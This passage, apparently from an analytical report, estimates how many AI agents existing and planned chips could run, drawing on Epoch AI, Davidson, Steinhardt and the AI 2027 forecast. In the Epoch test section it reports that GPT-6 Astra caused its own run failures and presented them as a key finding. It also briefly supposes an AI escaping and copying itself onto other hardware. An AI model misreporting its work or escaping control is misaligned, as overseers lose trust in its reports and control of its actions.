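If every attempt has the same chance p of success, a model needs 1 ÷ p attempts per success on average, and the computing per worker rises by the same factor. The cost data behind the chip-rental method at least partly omit this increase. caseymilkweed quotes METR's finding that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would, but this finding doesn't cover the cost of failed runs.

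For current models on well-defined coding tasks, the correction can be small. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on 21 tasks in Rails, a popular framework for building websites. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs. The runs took a median of 5.4 minutes each and cost $75 in total, or $1.19 per run and $1.29 per success. But the model failed every run of one task, and more retries might not have helped. If each task had three runs, that task accounts for three of the five failures. When failures cluster like this, 1 ÷ p underestimates the attempts needed for the hard tasks and overestimates them for the rest.

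On longer computer tasks, failures matter more. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 72.6% in simulations on the newer OSWorld 2.0, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%, at roughly 75 minutes. Dividing time by success rate gives about 55 minutes per success for Astra and 114 for Sol. Astra therefore did roughly twice as much work per session, mostly because it was faster.

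### Human checking

Someone also has to find out which attempts failed. Work done for an employer usually has no answer key, unlike a test, so a person has to spend time checking it.

Suppose that q is 0.1 and the model succeeds 90% of the time, both invented figures. Multiplying the 79 million workers from the 380-word rate by q gives 7.9 million, and then multiplying that by the success rate gives 7.1 million. Including weekends raises the count to about 10 million full-time workers. If a person needs one hour to check and repair every eight hours of the model's work, this would take 1.25 million full-time checkers. With fewer checkers, either some chips would sit idle or some work would go out unchecked.

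A good enough AI checker would remove this limit, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains why building one is difficult. GPT-5.5 produced a fake 3D render that a judge could catch only by opening the project and inspecting the geometry, which an AI that cannot reliably operate the software will not do. The same page cites GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, in which an automated grader agreed with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another.

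An experiment can avoid much of this arithmetic by measuring how much human time AI saves, after counting the time people spend checking its work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which participants had eight hours to make a program for adapting AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study covers only one task, and because it compares two models, it doesn't show how either group would have done without AI. But it measures hours of human work saved, which is closer to what an employer wants to know than a number of tokens.

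### Epoch AI's test on its own work

All these conversions assume that the model can do the job. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI tested this assumption on work that its staff do regularly. In the October round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). People graded the results against the standard they would apply to an employee.

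The top-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against reading this as 65% of a worker, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style. Staff would have rejected or revised each of these pieces of work from a colleague.

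*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported a new round with six models. None met the employee standard on any task, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch AI's general index of AI ability.

For these tasks, no AI worker could replace an employee without supervision, however many chips are available. This result partly reflects how Epoch AI chooses its tasks, because a test that drops each task once a model masters it will keep finding that models fail. For example, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

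The tasks are also a small sample from one research organisation, and other people's experience has been better. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, with important gaps that are hard to describe. Mollick's definition leaves out physical work and dealing with other people. The computer tasks it covers are only one part of most jobs, and someone still has to do the rest.

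## How many copies could the computers that trained a model run?

The computers that trained GPT-4 could have run roughly 300,000 copies of it at once, each writing 10 tokens per second. That figure comes from the oldest method of counting AI workers, which assumes that a developer runs a trained model on the same chips that trained it. An outsider who knows how much text the model was trained on and how long training took can estimate the number of copies without knowing the model's size or how many chips the developer used.

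### Why the size of the model cancels out

For each token of training text, the model makes a prediction, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, the same as generating a token. The chips then work backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about 4 more. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP. If training lasts T seconds, the cluster (the linked group of chips that does the training) performs 6ND ÷ T useful FLOP every second. Generating a token costs 2N, so:

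tokens per second = (6ND ÷ T) ÷ 2N = 3D ÷ T

N cancels out because a bigger model takes more compute to run but also needs a proportionally faster cluster to train in the same time. During training, the cluster processes D ÷ T tokens per second, and each takes as much compute as generating three tokens. The same cluster could therefore generate 3D ÷ T tokens per second. Dividing that by the number of tokens per second that one worker needs gives the number of workers.

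Lukas Finnveden derived the same result in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023). He concluded that the more compute a model takes to train, the more copies its training cluster can run, because bigger models need more data. DeepMind's Chinchilla research found that developers get the best model for a given amount of compute by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. Under that rule, a developer with 100 times the compute would use 10 times the parameters and 10 times the data. If the training time stays the same, the cluster can then run 10 times as many copies.

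### Davidson's estimate for GPT-4

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, worked out the GPT-4 figure in 2023. He started from an estimate that training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 115 days, or about 9.9 million seconds:

3 × 10^25 ÷ 9.9 million ≈ 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s

OpenAI had not published the number of parameters, so Davidson inferred it from the Chinchilla rule of 20 training tokens per parameter. With N parameters and D = 20N tokens, the training compute of 6ND is 120N², which implies about 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. Generating each token then takes 10^12 FLOP, so the cluster can produce 3 million tokens per second. The shortcut, 3 × 10 trillion ÷ 9.9 million, gives the same rate. If each copy generates 10 tokens per second, the cluster can run 300,000 copies.

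The result is fairly robust to changes in the inputs. Epoch AI later lowered its estimate of GPT-4's training compute to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and another estimate of the training time is 95 days. With both changes, the Chinchilla rule still gives about 3 million tokens per second. If GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model with about 176 billion active parameters, as outsiders believe, the same cluster could produce about 7 million tokens per second.

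Davidson extended the estimate to 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6 by assuming that each model would have 10 times the parameters and 10 times the data of the one before. On those assumptions, GPT-5 would have needed 10^13 FLOP per token, but Epoch AI estimates that it needs 100 to 600 billion. Epoch AI's median estimate of OpenAI's total output in 2025 is 19 trillion tokens a day, enough for about 22 million copies at the speed Davidson used. That output came from all the chips OpenAI used for inference, not from one training cluster, but it shows that this kind of extrapolation can be too low as well as too high.

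### Copies and copy-years

Some estimates of this kind count years of work, and readers easily mistake these for a number of copies running at once. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky wrote that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He assumed that such a system would arrive around 2036, take 10^30 FLOP to train and need 10^14 FLOP/s to run:

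10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 320 million years

The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training took. If it took a year, the cluster could run 320 million copies. If it took 100 days, the cluster must have been faster, and it could run nearly 1.2 billion. In either case, the copies would run for a combined 320 million years in the time the training took.

The result depends just as much on the computing power needed to run each copy. Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 FLOP/s was a tenth of the central estimate in his source, Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" study, which used the human brain to estimate how much computing AI would need. With the central estimate, the answer falls to 32 million years. Davidson once considered an AI that takes 10^36 FLOP to train and 10^16 FLOP/s to run, and got 3 trillion copies working for a year. Nobody had trained a human-level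 system when they made these estimates, so both numbers in each division were guesses.

*What will GPT-2030 look like?* (Steinhardt, 2023) starts with GPT-3, which took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train and uses 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token to run. The compute used to train it could therefore generate about 900 billion tokens, equivalent to 3,400 years of thought at a human thinking speed of 500 tokens per minute.

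Steinhardt then forecast a training run of 10^28 FLOP for 2030, about 33,000 times GPT-3's. Under the Chinchilla rule, the years of thought grow with the square root of training compute, or about 180-fold. GPT-3 was also about four times too large for its training budget, and correcting for this brings the total to 2.5 million years. Because developers might run short of good text, Steinhardt replaced the 180 with about 100 and settled on 1.8 million years, with a range of 400,000 to 10 million. The factors he gives multiply to about 1.4 million, but the difference is small compared with that range. If training lasts 1.2 years at most, the developer could run at least 1.5 million copies at human speed.

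Steinhardt expected each copy to run at five times human speed, and also wrongly concluded that the AI could therefore do the 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. A cluster that can run 1.5 million copies at human speed can run only 300,000 at five times that speed, so the work would take as long as the training did unless the developer had more hardware.

The same tradeoff applies to Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expects it to have millions of instances, each running at 10 to 100 times human speed, and says the number of instances matches projected cluster sizes for about 2027. Epoch AI's projections from 2024 imply that the largest training run in 2027 will use about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. If that run lasted 100 days and the model needed 10^12 FLOP per token, the cluster could produce 450 million tokens per second. That is enough for about 5 million instances at 10 times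 human thinking speed, but only about 500,000 at 100 times. So "millions" is reasonable at the lower speed, if the chips work as efficiently in inference as in training.

### Why the forecasts disagree

Forecasts of how many copies the same cluster could run can differ by a factor of 100,000 or more. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030. Finishing that run in 100 days requires a cluster that performs 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s. The table shows how many copies this cluster could run at 10 tokens per second each, under three assumptions about how much compute the model needs to run.

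| Cost of generating a token | FLOP per token | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Grows as fast as training compute, starting from GPT-3 | 2 × 10^17 | 10,000 |
| Grows with the square root of training compute (Chinchilla rule) | 8 × 10^13 | 28 million |
| Stays at Davidson's figure for GPT-4 | 10^12 | 2.3 billion |

The number of copies depends only on D, T and the speed of each copy, so these are in effect three assumptions about training data. In the top row, the developer puts all the extra compute into parameters and trains on no more text than GPT-3 had, which no developer would do. In the bottom row, the model stays the same size and the developer trains it on about 67 quadrillion tokens, nearly 7,000 times Davidson's figure for GPT-4.

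The middle row is the most believable of the three, and two other methods give similar numbers. If a human-level AI needs 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's figure for the brain, the cluster could run 23 million copies. A calculation from memory bandwidth gives 26 million, assuming the company has about 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030 and each generates 2.6 tokens per second. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the bandwidth calculation also uses the Chinchilla rule to estimate the model's size, and the brain figure is very uncertain. The true number may well be higher, since developers often train a smaller model on more data than the rule recommends to make it cheaper to run.

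*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) argued for something close to the bottom row. Aschenbrenner expected developers to be able to run perhaps 100 million human-equivalents once they had human-level AI, and soon afterwards to run them at 10 times human speed or more. He reasoned that better algorithms would offset the extra computing that larger models need, and pointed out that GPT-4 had become cheaper to use than GPT-3 was at its release. He also counted 100 tokens per minute as one person's inner monologue, a sixth of Davidson's rate, which by itself makes the workforce six times larger. Prices for the best models have not stayed flat since then. They rose fourfold from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2, although price is only a rough guide to how much computing a model uses.

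### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that chips are as productive in inference as in training. They are usually less productive in inference because of the memory limits on decoding. If a cluster achieved 40% of its theoretical maximum in training and 10% in inference, Davidson's 300,000 copies would fall to 75,000.

Long sessions reduce the number further. Epoch AI modelled inference on all the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, using measurements from real systems. It found that these chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second from a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on how much text each request contained. The formula has no term for session length, so it does not account for this fortyfold difference.

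Lower numerical precision increases the number of copies the computers could run, as does using the model to train a smaller one that does much of the same work.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, are a bigger problem for the early estimates. At 10 tokens per second, a copy writes 36,000 tokens in an hour, far fewer than the 100,000 to 1 million that GPT-5 needed for an hour of human software work. At GPT-5's rate, 3 million tokens per second would support between 11,000 and 110,000 workers. A calculation in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* also suggests that a copy uses more than 10 tokens per second. Anthropic spent about $22 per hour on each of its automated AI researchers, which at the model's listed prices would buy at most about a million output tokens, or 280 per second.

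Finnveden calculated in 2023 that a developer who trained a model for a year on a quarter of the world's GPUs and TPUs could then use them to produce about 23 million tokens per second, enough for roughly 500,000 sessions at 50 tokens per second. There are far fewer AI researchers than that, so AI could take over most AI research while each of its tokens was still worth less than a second of a researcher's thought. It would compensate by thinking for longer, splitting work into small pieces, or generating many solutions and picking the best.

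The number of copies depends on whether using more tokens can make up for lower quality, which Finnveden acknowledged as an assumption. If it can, the first AI able to do a researcher's job may need so many tokens per job that only a few copies can run at once. Davidson made the same point in his 2023 report on how quickly AI might advance, writing that the AI workforce could at first be smaller than the human one.

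Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed, changes the factor of 3 in the formula. Steinhardt gives the example of a model that writes 32 attempts at each problem and learns from five. Each token it learns from then takes as much compute as generating 8.4 tokens. If D includes only the tokens the model learned from, the cluster can produce 8.4D ÷ T tokens per second, nearly three times what the formula predicts. For models trained heavily in this way, dividing the cluster's computing speed by the compute needed to generate a token is safer.

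### One cluster or all the world's chips?

A developer's final training run uses only part of its computing power. The rest goes to experiments, other models and customers. Epoch AI has argued that developers should use roughly equal amounts of computing for training and inference, in which case a developer that stopped training could run about twice as many copies as its training cluster could alone. OpenAI's inference chips in 2025, at about 10^25 FLOP per day, could have done all the arithmetic in GPT-4's training in two or three days.

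Finnveden estimated that the world's GPUs and TPUs had a combined capacity of about 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s in 2023. At 50% utilisation, they could have run about 200 million copies of GPT-4 at Davidson's speed, compared with 300,000 on the training cluster, though many of those chips had too little memory to run such a large model efficiently.

The argument for basing the estimate on the world's compute instead of one cluster's is mainly economic. A company whose AI could do any remote job would earn more from a rented chip than any other customer could, so it could outbid them all, spend the earnings on more chips and continue until its AI ran on most of the world's hardware. If two companies had such an AI, they would bid against each other, and cloud providers' chips would run human-level AI whoever won. Those chips would also end up running human-level AI, without any bidding, if someone stole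 and published the model or if the AI escaped and copied itself.

The case for counting only the training cluster is that acquiring more computing takes time. Cloud providers have already promised much of their capacity to other customers under long contracts. The AI's developer can't turn computing into revenue until people buy what it offers. Rival developers will also bid for capacity, and a government that controlled the AI might refuse to run it on anyone else's machines. Steinhardt took a middle position, suggesting that a developer with strong reasons to expand might buy enough computing to run 10 times as many copies as its training cluster could.

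Both sides can be right about different periods. The single cluster is a sensible basis for the first weeks or months after training, but those months matter only if something in them changes what comes later. Cotra and Piper describe one possible change in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*. They argue that a lab whose AI could fully replace its employees would multiply its workforce 100,000-fold, and that those workers could develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year. The world's chips are the better basis for questions about the whole economy or about a model that anyone can download.

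The choice also affects how many people have to agree. A developer that owns its training cluster can run the smaller number of copies on its own machines, but to run the larger number it has to buy or rent more hardware from others.

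## How many AI workers could existing and planned chips support?

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 7 million people. A year later, its researchers estimated that the AI chips shipped worldwide from 2025 through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents on the best models, or nearly 2 billion on a cheaper one. The first estimate is in people's working days and the second is in simultaneous sessions, so they need to be converted to the same unit before they can be compared.

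### OpenAI's chips in 2025

The estimate for OpenAI is a chain of rough inputs:

| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| All of OpenAI's chips | 1.1 million H100-equivalents | Press reports, with a 90% interval of 800,000 to 1.4 million |
| Chips used for inference | 480,000 H100-equivalents | About 44% of the total |
| Useful compute | 10^25 FLOP per day | Utilisation of 5% to 30% |
| Compute per token | 100 to 600 billion FLOP | A guess that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters |
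| Output | 19 trillion tokens per day | Median of a hardware estimate and a usage estimate |
| One person's working day | 240,000 to 8 million tokens | Thinking speed and METR's software tasks |
| Workers | 7 million | 90% interval of 400,000 to about 300 million |

An H100 can theoretically do about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at 8-bit precision, so 480,000 of them could do 8 × 10^25 FLOP in a day. Epoch AI's figure of 10^25 FLOP is about 12% of that. The full calculation also allows for newer chips that can run faster at 4-bit precision.

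The usage estimate starts from the 2.6 billion messages a day that ChatGPT sent in June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. Epoch AI extrapolated this growth to about 4 billion messages a day by September. The resulting estimate of 20 trillion tokens a day would match the hardware estimate if GPT-5 used about 500 billion FLOP per token, near the top of Epoch AI's range. But OpenAI's chips may have been able to produce more tokens than they did, in which case a median that draws on usage is too low.

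The largest source of uncertainty is the number of tokens in a person's working day. The METR tasks alone give 2.4 to 24 million workers, and the median of 7 million is close to the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, so the thinking-speed figure seems to affect the top of the interval more than the median. To reach 300 million workers at 240,000 tokens each, OpenAI would need to produce 72 trillion tokens a day, which is within the hardware estimate's range of 10 to 100 trillion.

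Seven million digital workers would be more than three times the 2.1 million staff of the world's largest employer, and about 700 times the roughly 10,000 people at the leading AI developers. They would still be a tiny fraction of the world's workforce, and Epoch AI concluded that so few could not cause explosive economic growth even if they could do every job.

OpenAI has since disclosed the total power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converted to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Using this figure instead of 1.1 million, with everything else unchanged, raises the estimate from 7 million workers to about 11 million, which is a small change given that the estimate's interval spans a factor of 750.

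### The chips shipped from 2025 through 2027

The newer estimate is global and starts from the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which limits how many AI chips can be built. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI calculated the number of GB300-equivalent chips that projected HBM shipments for 2025 through 2027 could supply, then multiplied it by the number of agents each chip can serve. Each agent is counted as one continuous session with a model like those that power Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Meta's Muse.

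| Model | Agents running at once | Full-time employees with the same weekly hours |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 30 to 60 million | about 130 to 250 million |
| All the frontier models | 30 to 170 million | 140 to 720 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion | 8 billion |

The agent counts are from Stewart. Because a nonstop agent supplies the weekly hours of 4.2 full-time employees, dividing by 4.2 turns employees back into agents:

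- 140 million ÷ 4.2 ≈ 33 million agents
- 720 million ÷ 4.2 ≈ 171 million agents
- 8 billion ÷ 4.2 ≈ 1.9 billion agents

For comparison, the United States has about 342 million people, of whom roughly 100 million are knowledge workers. Even the lowest figure in the table exceeds the hours those 100 million people work.

The DeepSeek result also gives a rough chip count. Nvidia measured 57.5 DeepSeek agents per GB300 in the AA-AgentPerf test. If Epoch AI used a similar number, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million GB300-equivalents, or roughly 83 million H100-equivalents, because a GB300 has about 2.5 times the arithmetic speed of an H100.

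Most of those chips are recent or have yet to be made. At the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, the world had 1.9 million GB200 chips and 1.5 million GB300s, which together provided about 40% of its AI computing power. The entire stock of AI chips was therefore equivalent to about 8.5 million GB200s and GB300s, about a quarter of the 33 million.

Divided across 33 million chips, the estimate for Claude Fable 5 is one to two agents per chip. That is close to the one query per GB300 that Nvidia measured for Kimi K3, which may be similar in size to Claude Fable 5. The same hardware could run 30 to 60 times as many agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro as on Claude Fable 5.

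The comparison with employees counts only hours worked. Li and Bye note that agents can work much faster than people and that the quality of their work varies. Nvidia's 57.5 agents per chip had to write only 20 tokens per second each, or 1.7 million a day. If DeepSeek V4 Pro needs as many tokens for a day's work as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks, one agent running all week would do the work of 0.3 to 3 full-time employees, rather than the 4.2 implied by hours alone. The 1.9 billion agents would then match 0.6 to 5.7 billion people, and only on the kind of software work that METR tested.

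### Training, construction delays and revenue

The agent counts come from multiplying all the projected chips by the number of agents per chip, so they estimate how many agents could run if the owners used their chips for nothing else. In practice, developers use much of their hardware to train models and run experiments. If they used 44% for inference, as OpenAI did in 2025, the range for frontier models would fall from 30–170 million agents to about 13–75 million.

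The estimate also counts hardware when its memory ships, although Li and Bye warn that data-centre construction and other constraints could delay its use. Such delays matter because production is growing so fast that a large share of the chips will be new. The compute forecast for AI 2027 projects 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2027, including 60 million produced that year. If half of that year's chips still lacked a building or a power connection, 30% of the total would be idle.

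Li and Bye also checked whether anyone would pay for so many agents. They assumed only 20% of the compute would serve paying customers, at the prices AI companies currently charge software developers. Even so, annual revenue would be $2.6 to $5.3 trillion. Leading AI developers' revenue has recently grown about fivefold a year. If that continues, it will reach an annual rate of roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027, which would pay for only 4% to 8% of the compute at current prices.

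Sales are far below that today. Stewart's October 2026 figures put annualised revenue at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. Reaching $2.6 trillion would take about 25 times their combined revenue.

The upper end of the revenue range is twice the lower end, as is the case for the number of Claude Fable 5 agents. If the revenue figures assume that model, customers would pay about $440,000 a year for each of 6 to 12 million agents. That is $50 per hour of running time, or about $105,000 a year for an agent that runs only a full-time employee's hours. Some agents may be worth that much to an employer, but it is a high price for millions of agents that still need people to check their work.

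The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling by almost half every quarter, so prices will probably change by 2027. If they fall because models need less computing, the same chips can serve more agents, and revenue per chip need not fall. But revenue per chip will fall if prices drop because there are more agents than customers want. Li and Bye leave open whether demand will keep up with the new chips.

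### The AI 2027 forecast

Romeo Dean's April 2025 compute forecast for AI 2027 also begins with chip production, but it ends with the number of AI researchers that one leading company could run. Dean expected the quantity of chips produced to grow 1.65-fold a year, limited mainly by the supply of HBM and of advanced packaging, the manufacturing step that joins memory to processors. He expected better designs to make the chips 1.35 times as powerful each year. Together, these would raise the world's stock from about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

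By the last quarter of 2027, the leading company would be using about 15 million H100-equivalents. Dean's guess was that it would divide them like this:

| Use | Share of the company's compute |
|---|---|
| Research experiments | 35% |
| Generating training data | 22% |
| Training runs | 20% |
| Serving customers | 13% |
| Running AI researchers | 6% |
| Monitoring AI output | 4% |

So only about 1 million H100-equivalents would run the AI researchers. Dean thought a larger share would be wasteful because it would leave the researchers short of compute for their experiments.

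Dean imagined a specialised inference chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory, running a model with 10 trillion parameters. A thousand of these chips could run 440,000 copies of the model at 45 tokens per second each. Spreading each copy of the weights over ten chips and running only 1,000 sessions would raise the speed to 1,350 tokens per second each. Each session would be 30 times as fast, but total output would fall to about one-fifteenth.

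Dean chose settings between these extremes, starting at 300,000 copies in early 2027. By the end of that year, more chips and a smaller model would allow 600,000 copies, each running at 430 tokens per second. The total is about 260 million tokens per second, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of OpenAI in 2025. The forecast's summary instead gives about 1 million copies at 500 words per second, which would take 2.6 times as many tokens. The lower figure is safer to use because it appears in the forecast's detailed tables.

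Dean's forecast for the world's chips has held up well so far. Dean expected 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI put the stock at about 20 million in May 2026, and another of its counts that year gave 15 million. Dean's growth rate of 2.25-fold a year now looks a little low. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and Li found 2.6-fold growth in the most recent year.

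The HBM estimate gives a similar total for 2027. The DeepSeek result implies 83 million H100-equivalents, and adding the chips that existed at the end of 2024 brings the total to a little over 90 million, compared with Dean's 100 million. The two forecasts are only partly independent, since both depend on how much HBM manufacturers can make.

Dean underestimated how quickly AI spending and revenue would grow. He forecast that the world would spend $600 billion on AI data centres in 2026, but Epoch AI reported in May that annual AI capital spending was already approaching $1 trillion. He also expected the leading company's annualised revenue to reach $50 billion by the end of 2026, but Anthropic had passed that by October.

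The forecast that a few developers would come to use most of the world's compute is less certain. Dean put the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI development teams at Google and Meta at 21% at the end of 2024 and 65% at the end of 2027. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that most AI compute probably did not go to frontier developers. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents were 8.5% of the world's stock, close to the 9% that Dean expected for the leading company around the start of 2026. But Dean expected the leading company's share to reach 18% by late 2027. If it stayed at 8.5%, the company could run only about half as many AI researchers as it could with 18%.

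However, Dean's forecast may overestimate how much memory each session needs. It assumes that the cache for a session of 20,000 tokens takes up 25 gigabytes, or 1.25 megabytes per token, while DeepSeek V4 Pro needs at most 33 kilobytes per token. Real coding sessions are longer than Dean assumed, with a median input of 88,000 tokens in SemiAnalysis' recordings, but at DeepSeek's rate a session of that length would need only about 3 gigabytes. If the leading company's models have similarly compact caches, the same memory could hold several times as many sessions.

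### Estimates from outside the main forecasts

Two independent estimates also start from the world's stock of chips. For one of them, caseymilkweed used Epoch AI's figure of about 4 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia's installed chips at the end of 2024. If an hour of expert work takes half an hour of chip time, those chips could do 8 million hours of work every hour. caseymilkweed concludes that they could add about 1% to a workforce of about 1 billion knowledge workers.

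That comparison leaves out the hours when people are not working. Chips that supply 8 million hours of work every hour, day and night, do as much work as about 34 million people working 40-hour weeks, or 3.4% of the world's knowledge workers. The post also treats Nvidia's chips as the whole supply. Dean's estimate for all AI chips at that date was 8.5 million H100-equivalents, which would raise the result to about 71 million people, or about 7% of knowledge workers rather than 1%.

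caseymilkweed expected the share to reach 10% in 2026 and 100% in 2027 if the cost of inference kept falling at least tenfold a year. The cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen that fast. Yet Epoch AI's estimate for frontier models through 2027 equals only 14% to 72% of 1 billion full-time workers, and that is before any deduction for training. One reason is that people who move to the newest models do not get the whole saving.

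The second estimate is much lower. In March 2026, 01.me calculated that all the world's AI compute could support 6.8 million "digital employees", slightly fewer than Epoch AI had estimated for OpenAI alone. The calculation assumes 100 tokens per second, a 40-hour week and 50% utilisation. At that speed, one digital employee would produce 2.9 million tokens in eight hours, so 6.8 million of them would produce at most 20 trillion a day. Epoch AI thought that OpenAI was already producing about that much in 2025, with less than a tenth of the world's chips. 01.me's figure is therefore probably too low, unless typical agent sessions are far more demanding than ChatGPT conversations.

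### Why the results differ

The last column of this table shows how many people working 40-hour weeks each H100-equivalent would match, which removes the effect of the number of chips.

| Date | Whose compute | Method | Result | People per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | All Nvidia chips at the end of 2024 | Cost of chip time per hour of expert work | 8 million hours of work per hour | 8 |
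| April 2025 | 6% of one leading company's chips in late 2027 | Memory size and bandwidth | 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second | 80 |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's inference chips | Tokens per day ÷ tokens per working day | 7 million workers | 20 |
| March 2026 | The world's chips | Agents writing 100 tokens per second | 6.8 million workers | 0.3 |
| October 2026 | Chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 | HBM shipments × agents per chip, frontier models | 30 to 170 million agents | 2 to 9 |
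| October 2026 | Chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 | HBM shipments × agents per chip, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion agents | 96 |

Four entries in the last column need extra assumptions. The figure of 80 uses AI 2027's human thinking speed of 10 words per second. The figure of 0.3 uses Epoch AI's count of 20 million H100-equivalents. Both October 2026 figures use the 83 million implied by Nvidia's DeepSeek measurement.

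Epoch AI's result for frontier models is much higher in 2026 than in 2025 because the later estimate covers about 170 times as much hardware, measured in H100-equivalents. The estimated number of full-time workers is only about 14 to 73 times as high, because each chip matches fewer people in the later estimate.

The number of agents that a given set of chips can run depends most on the choice of model. Switching from Claude Fable 5 to DeepSeek V4 Pro raises that number up to 63-fold. An employer would gain that much only on jobs that DeepSeek V4 Pro can do about as well as Claude Fable 5.

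The definition of a worker can change the result severalfold. Dean's 600,000 copies match about 80 million people at the human thinking speed AI 2027 uses. If each person's working day instead takes 2.7 million tokens, the number implied by Epoch AI's median for OpenAI, the copies match about 11 million people.

The share of chips available for agents matters less, but using all the chips instead of the 20% in Li and Bye's revenue check would still multiply the number of agents by five.

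The number of existing chips is the most precisely known input. Epoch AI's two counts of the world's chips differ by about a third, and its 90% interval for OpenAI's total in 2025 runs from 800,000 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents. A perfect count would therefore barely narrow the estimates of how many AI workers the chips could support. Developers could narrow those estimates much more by publishing how many sessions of their best models each chip serves, and how many tokens those models use on work that customers accept.

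## How fast is capacity growing, and what could slow it?

The world's AI chips could run about 4.6 times as many agents in mid-2026 as they could a year earlier. That pace probably won't last, because part of it came from the switch to a new generation of chips, and shortages of memory, power or money could slow growth further. The number of human-equivalent workers grows much faster than the hardware if they only have to match today's models, and perhaps more slowly if each one has to be the best AI available.

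### The growth equation

The number of workers is the available compute divided by the compute each worker needs. Its growth over a year is therefore:

growth in workers = growth in chips × gain in inference per chip × gain from software ÷ growth in tokens per worker

Growth in chips is measured by total arithmetic speed, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. The gain in inference per chip covers other hardware improvements, mainly better memory and faster links, that let chips of the same speed serve more agents. Software gains come from better serving programs and from small models that can now do what only large ones could before. Tokens per worker rise when models reason for longer or take on jobs with more steps.

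| Factor | Change per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2.6× | World's 8-bit computing power, year to mid-2026 |
| Inference per chip | 1.8× | Growth in agent capacity (4.6×) ÷ growth in chips (2.6×) |
| Software, at a fixed level of ability | Roughly 5× | Fall in AI prices that better chips don't explain |
| Tokens per worker | 1× at a fixed level of ability, more for the best models | Already included in the price data at a fixed level |

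With these figures, the number of workers at a fixed level of ability grows about 23-fold in a year. The chip figures are based on sales data and are much more reliable than the software figure, which is a rough inference from prices.

### Chips sold and chips in existence

Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, led by Nvidia's new H100. The total stock of chips, which determines how many agents can run, grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

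The two rates are close because a stock that starts small eventually grows at the same rate as its yearly additions, if those additions grow steadily. The stock grew faster in earlier years, and its average growth since 2022, about 3.3-fold a year, includes the surge of 2023. With growth of 2.6-fold a year, about 62% of the computing power in existence in mid-2026 was less than a year old.

Epoch AI found some evidence that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but it was not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Google's chips had no such lull. Broadcom, which produces them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power in its third fiscal quarter, twice as much as in its second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

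### Why agent capacity grew faster than computing power

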